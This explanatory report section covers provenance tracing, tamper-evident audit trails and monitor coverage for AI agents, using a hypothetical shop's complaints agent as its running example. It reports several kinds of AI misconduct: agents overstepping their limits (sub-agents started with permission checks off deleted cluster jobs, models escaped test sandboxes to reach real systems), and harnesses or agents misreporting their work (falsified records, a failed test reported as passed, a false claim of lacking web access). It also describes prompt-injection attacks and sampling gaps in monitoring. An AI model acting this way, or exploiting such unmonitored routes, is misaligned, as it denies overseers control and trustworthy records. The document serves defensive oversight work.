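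To test detection, Zheng and colleagues had an agent clone and build a program whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. Following those instructions, the agent read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and sent the contents to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. The second model reported a likely attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

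In another case, an agent repeated a web search with the same invalid arguments, and the second model identified the loop. AgentSight also recorded six coding agents working on one repository. The merged record contained 3,153 events and showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they needed the same locked files. A log of the agents' messages might have shown none of this, since the conflict arose in the file system.

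These cases show that AgentSight can produce a useful record, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. An overseer needs to know how often the second model would raise an alarm over an ordinary build, because many harmless programs read `/etc/passwd` to turn user numbers into names.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is harmful. If a monitor catches that one and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive about 100 false alarms for each real one. At 0.1%, they receive about ten. Correctly detecting a single attack doesn't establish this rate or how often AgentSight attaches an event to the wrong response. Such a mismatch could lead an overseer to blame the wrong instruction even when the alarm is justified.

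Researchers can measure such errors by building enough test cases with known answers. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests NeuroTaint, a method for detecting whether untrusted text influenced an agent's later actions. In 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint missed 13 cases of influence and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an earlier method, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, so it was wrong about half the time. FIDES treated any path from the untrusted text to the action as strong evidence of influence.

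The cases NeuroTaint missed also suggest a weakness in matching arguments. In three of them, the untrusted text changed what the agent did but left few recognisable traces in the arguments of the final action. Most of the others involved text whose meaning had passed through several steps. AgentSight would probably have trouble with such cases too, because it looks for the same names and commands in the agent's stated intent and in its effects on the system. For example, if a hidden instruction persuades the shop's agent to be generous, the credit it then issues might not contain any of the instruction's words.

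### Effects that appear after the agent has finished

Ancestry and timing both fail if an agent leaves something behind for another program to run. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, the Linux program that starts jobs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives an attacker remote access to the machine. The agent may have exited by then. Ancestry fails because cron isn't the agent's descendant, and timing fails because an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds.

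The tool AgentLoupe creates an identifier for each exchange when the agent sends a prompt. The identifier passes to any process the agent starts, any file that process writes, and any program that later opens the file. When cron reads the new schedule and runs the script, the resulting connection has the identifier of the original exchange. Each new prompt gets a new identifier that references the old one, so that one poisoned file doesn't merge all later work into a single chain.

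AgentLoupe traced the delayed attack back to the exchange that created it. It also handled a case where one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file called AGENTS.md and a later session read and followed it. Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a side-by-side test on such attacks to future work. AgentLoupe slowed the three workflows by 4.5% to 8.0%, more than AgentSight on two of them and about the same on the third.

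Labels can also spread too far. If a labelled process writes to a shared settings file, every program that reads the file gets the label, even if the agent's change didn't affect that program. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds wrong links or misses real ones.

Agent-Warden, the tool that Cui and colleagues built, has similar limits. It follows processes and files but doesn't record prompts, so it can link an effect to an agent but not to an instruction. It reconstructed the whole chain in their scripted task in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two versions and two processor types. Because the task was the same every time, this shows that the tool gives consistent results but doesn't show that it is accurate on varied work. When a process ends, Agent-Warden links it to its parent, even if the parent never used its output. The tool can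 also lose its labels when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

### When the effect occurs in another program or on another machine

Most of the agent's work in the shop is changing a database, and process ancestry is of little use there because the database server is a long-running program that the agent didn't start. When the agent requests a credit, the server writes the new balance itself, often together with changes that other users requested. AgentSight could record the agent's connection to the server, but not the change that followed.

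Labels don't solve this problem well either, because the kernel handles files, and a single database file can hold thousands of customers' balances. A label on that file would link the agent to all those balances. This limits what a monolith gains from running on one machine. The operating system may show that the agent contacted the application, but only the application or its database can identify the row that changed.

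Each machine has its own kernel, with its own processes and events. AgentSight can show that the agent's machine opened a connection to billing at 2:05, but an overseer needs an identifier that the request contained and billing recorded to link that request to the credit.

The harness can send a trace identifier with its request, as one service does when it calls another. If the agent uses four tools to settle the complaint, the harness can put the same identifier on all four requests. This provides the link that neither version of the shop could produce from its own records. It works for both versions if each part of the shop stores the identifier with the change it makes.

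The monolith again has fewer places where the identifier can be lost. But a company that already traces requests reliably across its services has done most of the work of preserving the identifier, and may be better placed to link intent to effects than a company whose monolith discards the identifier on receipt.

An agent with a shell can still break the link in either version. The harness adds its trace identifier only to the headers of requests it sends itself. If the agent writes its own `curl` command (a standard program for sending web requests), the request won't carry the identifier unless the command includes it. AgentSight would record the command, but the shop would record a request with no known origin. A company could avoid this by giving the agent specific tools instead of a shell, or by routing all its requests through a gateway that adds the identifier.

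### Failures that surface many steps later

Suppose the shop splits the work between two agents. A planning agent reads the complaint, mistakes one missing lamp for two, and tells a refunds agent to refund 80 euros. The refunds agent does so. Its prompt, tool call and the change in the database all match, so an overseer who checks only that step will find nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues describe in their survey how planning errors can spread to later steps even before any individual agent has acted. The fault may not lie with any one agent, for instance when two subtasks depend on each other. Moshkovich and Zeltyn found in 2025 that few tools captured the causal links between agents' decisions, the behaviour of the tools those agents used, and the failures that people eventually noticed.

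Messages between agents are useful evidence but can be wrong. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each work in a separate environment and argues that evaluators must check claims such as "I fetched it" against the state of that environment. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages with a shell script. The study also notes that a fact can appear in a message and never reach either agent's records. In the shop, the message "stock corrected" doesn't establish that the count changed.

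*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, August 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that traces teams of LLM agents and can also disrupt them on purpose. It records one span for the whole session and, within it, a span for each phase of the work, agent step, model call, tool call and message sent or received. The sending agent's program passes the trace identifier along with the message, so the receiver's work joins the same trace. A message span contains the names of both agents, a short preview of the text and a digital fingerprint. An overseer can use the fingerprint to check whether the message that arrived was the one sent.

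The tool can also introduce faults at the same points in the program. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out, or return a garbled model response. The faulty run has the same kinds of span as a normal one, plus a note of what was changed, so engineers can compare the two.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested it on 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task per condition. They added a one-second delay at a single point early in the run and measured amplification:

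*amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay*

A value of 1 means that a one-second delay made the run one second longer. In a simple two-agent team, the average was 1.05 for delaying the first model call and 1.30 for delaying the message between the agents. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test software, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, so a one-second delay was associated with roughly a minute of extra running time.

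The medians in ChatDev were much lower, at 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, so a minority of very long runs raised the averages. The length of some of those runs may have little to do with the delay, because agents can take a different course each time they attempt a task. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report how much ChatDev's normal runs differ from one another, which would help separate the delay's effect from ordinary variation. Their results suggest that a small disturbance can have large effects far downstream, but the size of the amplification is uncertain.

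Planted faults could also supply the known answers that AgentSight's case studies lack. An experimenter who cuts one sentence from the planning agent's message knows the cause of the errors that follow, and can count how often an overseer traces them back to the missing sentence. Seyedghorban and colleagues haven't yet run that experiment. They measured how delays affected running time, but not how they affected the quality of the work. Their tool also doesn't rank possible causes, so engineers still have to read the traces.

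## Audit trails, identity and the reliability of the record

Months after the agent settled the complaint, the customer or an accountant may dispute the 40-euro credit. The shop then has to establish which agent issued it, for whom and with what permission, and persuade an outsider that nobody has edited the evidence since. An audit trail is a record designed to settle such disputes, which traces and debugging logs often can't do because engineers design them to find faults.

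### What an audit entry contains

Developers write debugging logs for themselves. Each programmer decides what to log and how to word it, and a missing line is only a nuisance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that an audit trail, by contrast, needs a fixed set of fields, an entry for every decision, and protection against undetected changes. Each entry should also make sense on its own and point to related entries, so that an investigator can tell a missing record from an action that never happened.

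By this standard, AgentTrace, the logging package from AlSayyad and colleagues, is closer to a debugging log than an audit trail, because it stores only summaries of arguments and lets the agent keep running when logging fails. For an audit trail, the shop would store the full arguments and might have billing refuse any credit it can't log.

Suppose a support clerk named Keller handed the complaint to the agent. Besides the time and the trace identifier, the entry for the credit could contain:

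| Field | Entry for the credit |
|---|---|
| **Agent instance** | complaints-agent, session 5f21 |
| **Model version** | The model's name and version, with the versions of its instructions and tool definitions |
| **Person represented** | M. Keller, support clerk |
| **Authority** | Grant g-204: credits of up to 50 euros for complaint 7731, valid until 6 p.m. |
| **Action and arguments** | Issue credit; customer 8812; 40 euros |
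| **Result** | Accepted; billing transaction b-9917 |
| **State before and after** | Balance of 0 euros; balance of 40 euros |

The session number is necessary because many copies of one agent may run at once. The model version matters because an agent can behave differently after an upgrade. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) also recommends recording the versions of the tool definitions and of controls such as approval steps. Without them, nobody can confirm that the agent in the record is the one the company documented. The earlier balance helps the shop reverse the credit. If one entry's final balance doesn't match the next entry's starting balance, there was a change that nobody recorded.

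Audit records can easily leave out an action's arguments. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao points out that these include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry with only those fields would show that the agent issued a credit, but not whether it was for 40 euros or 4,000.

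No single program starts with all this information. The harness has the model version, the server that issues permissions has the grant, and billing has the two balances. In the monolith, the application can write the audit entry in the same transaction as the credit, so the database stores both or neither. A microservice can do the same in its own database, but if the shop wants one central audit trail, the service also has to send a copy there, which may arrive late or get lost.

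### Who acted, and for whom

Suppose the clerks' order screen, a nightly script and the agent all log in to billing as `support-app`. Every credit in the record then has the same name beside it, so an overseer can't tell the agent's credits from the clerks'. If the agent used Keller's login instead, the record would show Keller's name beside actions Keller may never have seen.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how companies can avoid this with existing standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and credentials that prove the identifier belongs to it. The paper advises against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs commonly use, because a key works for anyone who holds it and doesn't identify the holder.

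A separate account identifies the agent but not the person it represents. A delegated credential can name both. With OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Keller signs in to an authorization server and approves the agent's request to settle complaint 7731.
2. The server issues a signed, short-lived token. It names Keller as the subject and the agent as the actor, and it lists what the agent may do.
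3. The harness attaches the token to the agent's request. The model never sees the token, because a hidden instruction in a complaint could persuade the model to reveal it.
4. The complaints service verifies the signature and writes both names into its audit entry.

The complaints service now has to call the other three services. Suppose it passes both names on to billing and orders, but inventory is an older service that accepts only the complaints service's own account. The audit entries would then name these callers:

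| Service | Caller in its audit entry |
|---|---|
| **Complaints** | complaints-agent, for M. Keller |
| **Billing** | complaints-agent, for M. Keller, through the complaints service |
| **Orders** | complaints-agent, for M. Keller, through the complaints service |
| **Inventory** | complaints service |

The inventory entry is accurate, since the complaints service did send the request, but it omits both the agent and Keller. If the trace identifier survived, an overseer can use it to find both names in the complaints service's entry. Otherwise the stock change looks like any other that the complaints service makes. Tallam describes this as a general weakness of authorization systems, which tend to keep only one caller from a chain, usually the most recent.

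Gateways and proxies can lose the identity too. They often end one encrypted connection and open another, so, as Kasselman and colleagues explain, an identity that belongs only to the connection doesn't reach the service behind them. A signed token does reach the service because it is inside the request. But the token may have expired by the time the email queue's worker sends the apology, so the queued job has to include the two names as ordinary data.

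In the monolith, the identity doesn't have to cross a network, but it can still be lost at the database. Applications commonly use one database account for all their work, so the database's log would attribute changes by Keller, the agent and the nightly script to the same account. The application has the names and must write them into the audit trail itself. If someone gives the agent the application's database password, changes the agent makes directly in the database bypass that step.

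### Evidence of permission

A record that a person clicked "approve" may not prove that the agent had permission. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the statement testable, Zhao narrows it to emails sent with attachments in March and requires each one to be covered by a permission that a signed-in person granted beforehand for that recipient and that file. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a separate record.

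All three records match for one email. The authorization server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent cited that grant when it sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged delivery of the same file to the same recipient. For another email, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the authorization server has no matching grant. If the server's log for that period is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. A third email can't be judged either way, because the agent's entry doesn't identify a grant and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration.

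The chat confirmation is weak evidence because the program under scrutiny recorded it, and because nothing ties it to a particular recipient and file. Even a proper grant proves only that someone using the account approved the email, not that they understood what they were approving.

### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A person with access to the log could still change an entry afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. For SHA-256, a common hash function, any change to the text almost certainly produces a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

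*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

A toy version of H, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount of the credit and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 11. The agent issues credits of 40, 45 and 20 euros, and someone later changes the 45 to 5.

| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 17 | 40 | 17 |
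| **2** | 45 | 64 | 5 | 24 |
| **3** | 20 | 68 | 20 | 88 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 24 where the log has 64, so the second entry is the first sign of a change. The toy function is easy to fool, because an amount of 145 also gives 64, but finding another input that gives the same result is infeasible with SHA-256. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, uses the same method with SHA-256 and adds a sequence number to each entry, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

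Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace 64 with 24 and 68 with 88. The forged chain is consistent, so only someone who already has the original final hash, 68, can detect the forgery. Detecting entries deleted from the end also requires that hash. If someone deletes the third entry, the remaining hashes, 17 and 64, still form a valid chain. The shop therefore needs to send its latest hash regularly to someone who can't alter the log, such as an outside timestamping service. If it does so once an hour, someone could still rewrite or remove up to an hour of recent entries undetected.

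The chain also can't reveal an event that never entered it. If the agent issued a fourth credit and no program logged it, the three existing entries would still verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Detecting the missing credit requires comparing the audit trail with another source that recorded all four, such as billing's own list of transactions.

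### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To verify one entry against the latest hash in a plain chain, an auditor has to recompute every hash after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. With four entries, the log hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes these in pairs to get AB and CD, and hashes those two together to get a single value, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the shop supplies the entry and the hashes D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, hashes C with D to get CD, then hashes AB with CD and compares the result with the root.

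Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events required 3 kilobytes of proof. A related proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, uses both kinds of proof.

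The small size of the proof also helps with privacy. A customer who disputes a credit can verify the entry about it without seeing anyone else's. But the customer must get the root from a trustworthy source, because the shop could otherwise keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator. A Merkle tree, like a hash chain, covers only events that somebody recorded.

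### Why the agent must not be able to write to the store

An agent that can edit the audit store could erase evidence without intending to deceive, for example by clearing old files to free disk space. It could also erase evidence to conceal a failure or because it followed a hidden instruction. It is safest for the services that carry out the actions to write the entries, using accounts that can add entries but not change or delete them. The harness can also record its own version of events, as long as the store labels it as the harness's.

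In a monolith, the audit trail often sits in the same database as the orders and balances. This is convenient for transactions, but an agent with the application's database password could change both a balance and the record of the change. The shop would need a separate database account for audit entries and a copy of the trail outside the database.

A protected store can still hold a false record if the harness is its only source. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a harness's record of its own run to hearsay in court. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made it falsify its record as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 because nobody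 had changed the false entries after aider wrote them.

Records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs, and nothing in those records showed the gap.

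Careful reading doesn't reliably catch falsified records either. Dai and colleagues gave three models and a group of human annotators records in which they had altered a single item:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 49% | 5% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 49% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 85% | 42% |
| **Annotators, majority of three** | 37% | 10% |

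A mechanical comparison with an independent record did far better. The team kept a ledger outside the harness, which logged all traffic between harness and model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. Using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, 37 of 115 unaltered records had triggered false alarms until the team extended its list of harmless differences.

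The ledger also exposed a harness that reported a failed software test to its own model as passed. The false result appeared in both the record and the model traffic, but the ledger included the test process's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11 cases where the test had failed. These runs lasted at most seven minutes and took place in a sandbox that the team controlled.

The distributed shop keeps independent records because billing, orders and inventory each write their own log. If someone falsifies the inventory log, it won't match the other two. In the monolith, one program writes every record, unless the shop also exports the database's own log of changes. The distributed shop loses its advantage if one administrator can edit all the logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that when a company runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to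 trust the company. Dai and colleagues found a partial solution in the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, which matched their ledger exactly and which the sandbox's operator couldn't change.

### A draft standard and a legal duty

If each service in the shop names its fields differently, an overseer has to translate between them. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a common structure in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF's copy of *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) defines four types of record, which would cover the shop as follows:

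- **Interaction records** contain Keller's instructions to the agent and any approvals or refusals.
- **Action records** describe each action at the place where it took effect, such as billing for the credit.
- **Delegation records** show one agent giving another part of its authority, for example when a planning agent lets a refunds agent pay out up to 40 euros.
- **Authorization transition records** show changes in permission, such as a manager raising the agent's limit from 50 to 80 euros.

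A shared identifier links the four types. The sample action record has fields for the agent, the user it acts for, the chain of delegation and the permission in force. But it has none for the arguments, the result, the model version or the state before and after the action, so the shop would need to add them. The draft describes its field names as placeholders.

The draft also combines two kinds of assurance. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured. A transparency log registers the record in an append-only list and issues a receipt, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Neither helps when a service refuses to record what happened, or when the operators of all the parts collude.

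*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), revised in September, would extend the W3C headers that carry trace identifiers to include information about identity, delegation and permissions. Companies that already pass trace identifiers on reliably would find it easier to adopt.

The proposal has little institutional backing so far. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for an IETF session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined in July. The September revision is still an individual draft and expires in March 2027. The identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September. Companies can therefore expect a standard way to identify agents sooner than a standard format for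 audit records.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's complaints agent probably falls outside both groups. Zhao also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company might comply and still be unable to prove who approved a given action.

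### The costs of complete records

An entry with full arguments may include the customer's address, the text of the complaint and anything else the customer mentioned. The identifier that links the shop's records also lets anyone with access to them follow one customer across every service. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a hash of sensitive content and keeping the content elsewhere. The registration still shows when an interaction took place. Predictable content can also be recovered from its hash by guessing. If the content is just an amount of up to 50 euros, there are only 5,000 possibilities to try, so the shop should add a long random value before hashing and keep that value secret.

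*aiAuthZ* allows sensitive content to be deleted without breaking a chain in which every entry depends on the one before. The system stores the content in encrypted form and computes the chain from a hash of the content. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry and its hash, so the chain still verifies. An overseer can then prove that the agent issued a credit and that billing accepted it, but can no longer read the complaint.

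Logs can also expose passwords. If an agent runs a command that includes a database password, a log of the command's full arguments will contain the password, and anyone who can read the log can use it. Keeping credentials away from the model prevents some of these cases, but a service that logs whole requests may still store the tokens attached to them. Tallam's design lets the system redact a field before sealing the entry. Redacting it afterwards would break the seal, unless the system had stored the content separately, as *aiAuthZ* does.

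Storage is usually a smaller problem. An audit trail can't rely on sampling, as large tracing systems do, but it needs full entries only for actions that matter. At 2 kilobytes per entry, a million actions a day would need about 730 gigabytes a year. Copies of large files before and after each change would need much more. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The version they stored took up 2.78 times as much space as those records, because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step and the team kept each copy.

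Complete logs also preserve text written by strangers. A customer could end a complaint with an instruction to issue a 50-euro credit to another account. The complaints agent might ignore the instruction, but it would remain in the audit trail, and an agent that reads the logs weeks later to investigate an error might follow it. A hash chain would not prevent this, because it can show only that the text has not changed since it was logged. Tallam's general approach to hidden instructions is to restrict the actions an agent can take rather than try to recognise every malicious text. For the shop, this would mean denying the log-reading agent permission to issue credits or change orders.

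## Which agent activity the monitors cover

An audit trail is useful only if it is reviewed, and staff can't review every action when a company's agents take thousands a day. Such companies rely on monitors, which are programs or models that examine agent activity and flag or block some of it. A monitor's coverage is the share of agent activity it examines. Coverage depends heavily on how many separate routes lead to a model or tool, because somebody has to connect the monitor to each route.

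### Counting the routes

Suppose the shop's complaints agent runs in a harness that copies every prompt, reply and tool call to a monitor. Over the following year, staff start using models in other ways, and the shop ends up with five routes:

| Route | What the shop has to do to monitor it |
|---|---|
| **Complaints agent in its harness** | Nothing more |
| **A developer's script that calls the model provider directly** | Add monitoring code to the script |
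| **A coding agent on the server cluster** | Configure its harness to export records from every machine |
| **An agent inside a vendor's support software** | Get records from the vendor, in whatever form the vendor offers |
| **Sub-agents, which the complaints agent starts to do parts of its work** | Check that they inherit the harness's monitoring settings |

If the shop forgets one of these connections, the monitor raises no alarms about that route, and its dashboard looks the same as if the agents there had behaved perfectly.

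The shop could merge most of these routes by putting a gateway, a single point through which requests must pass, in front of the model provider. If only the gateway has the shop's key to the provider, the monitor covers a new script from its first request. The monitor still wouldn't cover the vendor's agent, which uses the vendor's key.

A single coverage figure for all routes can be misleading. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 requests a day to the model provider, and 9,800 come from the complaints harness. A monitor that reads only those 9,800 has 98% coverage, but the other 200 may include requests from the coding agent, which may be able to delete the order database. The shop would learn more from a coverage figure for each route, next to a list of what agents on that route can do. It can also check for uncovered routes by comparing the monitor's count with the provider's bill. If the provider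 charges for 10,000 requests and the monitor received 9,800, some requests are taking a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

Dividing the host system into services doesn't by itself add routes to the model. A monolithic shop with five routes needs five connections to the monitor, while a distributed shop with one gateway needs one. Tool calls are easier to monitor in the monolith, because one application receives them all and can copy them to the monitor. In the distributed shop, an agent might call the billing, orders and inventory services directly, and each would need its own connection unless the calls went through a second gateway.

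### Anthropic's sampling rates

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action before it runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is, lists the sampling rates for monitoring after the fact. One of the two monitors reads only completions (what the model wrote), while the other also reads the prompt.

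As with sampled traces, a monitor that samples each action independently at rate *r* has a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ of examining at least one of *n* actions. The last two columns apply this formula to Anthropic's rates:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Rate | Chance that it examines any of ten actions | Actions needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses** | Completion | 100% | 100% | 1 |
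| **Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses** | Prompt and completion | 25% | 94% | 3 |
| **Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use** | Completion | 5% | 40% | 14 |
| **Other internal traffic with signs of tool use** | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 2% | 347 |
| **All other traffic** | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 0.2% | 3,466 |

At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance that the monitor examines none of the ten actions is 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%. If an agent on that route took ten harmful actions, Anthropic would most likely have a record of them that no monitor had read.

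The share of agent activity that the monitors read depends largely on the software it runs through. Anthropic's staff share a few common harnesses, and one monitor reads every completion from these harnesses that includes extended reasoning. If someone runs an agent with their own script, the monitors may read only one in 500 of its requests.

The two monitors also differ in what they can assess. If the shop's agent decides to issue a credit, a monitor that reads only the completion receives the decision and the stated reason but not the customer's complaint, so it can't assess whether the customer was owed anything.

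A harness like Codex sends the conversation so far with each new request, so a monitor that reads the prompt may also see earlier steps. One sample from late in a session can reveal much of what came before. This probably explains why about half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the second monitor at some point, even though it samples only a quarter of the impactful tool calls. The table may therefore underestimate that monitor's coverage of long sessions. The table may overestimate coverage if a company samples whole sessions instead of single actions, because the company then reads all ten actions of a session or none of them. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of reading them is 0.2%, not 2%.

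A monitor can examine a harmful action and fail to recognise it, so the share it catches depends on both its recognition rate and the sampling rate. On thinly sampled routes, a company gains far more by sampling more traffic than by improving the monitor. For example, a monitor that recognises 80% of the harmful actions it examines would catch 0.16% of all harmful actions on a route sampled at 0.2%. A perfect monitor would catch 0.2%, while the original monitor would catch 20% if the company sampled a quarter of the traffic.

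A person then has to look at what the monitor flags. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers. Models make nearly all the decisions about which sessions a person sees.

Outsiders have limited ways to check these figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked from the report alone, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March testing the monitoring itself and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic knew its coverage was incomplete, since it had named better coverage of internal monitoring as a goal in its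 April risk update.

OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents: a model reads an agent's reasoning and actions after the session and flags suspicious cases for people to review. Coding agents are a natural place to start because many employees use the same tool, so connecting a monitor to it once covers all of them. Even complete coverage of that tool wouldn't show how much of employees' other activity with models anyone reads. Anthropic's table gives this information for its own traffic, and very little of the activity in the last two rows is read.

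### An agent that nobody was recording

Anthropic's report also describes an agent outside all of these categories. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked servers) with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of its models, and its automated after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover it either. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. The monitoring also didn't cover the sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs people had submitted to run on the cluster.

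Staff found out about the agents because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record of what the sub-agent read and wrote. A cluster's log might show which account deleted which jobs and when, but not whether the sub-agent had misread a list, misunderstood its task or ignored an instruction, and those errors need different fixes.

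The discovery also depended on the kind of harm, because people notice when their jobs vanish. If an unrecorded agent had changed one number in a configuration file, or credited the wrong customer in the shop, the effect might have gone unnoticed for months. A company that finds one unmonitored agent through visible damage therefore has reason to suspect that others have done less visible damage.

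Anthropic has since introduced blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from starting that way. At the time of the report, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls make it harder to open an unmonitored route.

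### A setting that disabled a classifier and its records

A company can fail to notice that the monitor on a route has stopped working. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access through these vendors and exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which most of the coverage had focused on.

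The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they flagged. For eleven months, reviewers received no flags from this route, just as they would have if every conversation had been harmless. The agents that diagnosed failures in TrainTicket made a similar mistake when they assumed that a silent service was healthy.

These were conversations with contractors and didn't involve agents changing live software, but the same fault could affect a monitor on any route. The shop could guard against it by logging how many items the monitor examined as well as how many it flagged. If there were no flags, the log would show whether the monitor had examined 12,000 tool calls, which is mildly reassuring, or none, which means it is off. The shop could also send a daily test message that should trigger the classifier and have a separate program check that the flag arrived.

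Anthropic had lost the flags, but it ran a newer model over the conversation transcripts it had kept. Outside deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is weaker evidence than a working classifier would have provided, because it depends on which transcripts the company kept and what the newer model could recognise. The review also came too late to block anything. The company could still draw some conclusion about these conversations, which it could not do about the intentions of the agent that deleted the jobs.

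### Searching stored transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching previously unread transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day it found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

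The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic conceded that both it and the partner that ran the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or the network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic later explained that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't give the sampling rate for these tests. The chance of picking at least one of the six runs would have been about 1.2% at a sampling rate of 0.2%, and about 82% at a rate of 25%.

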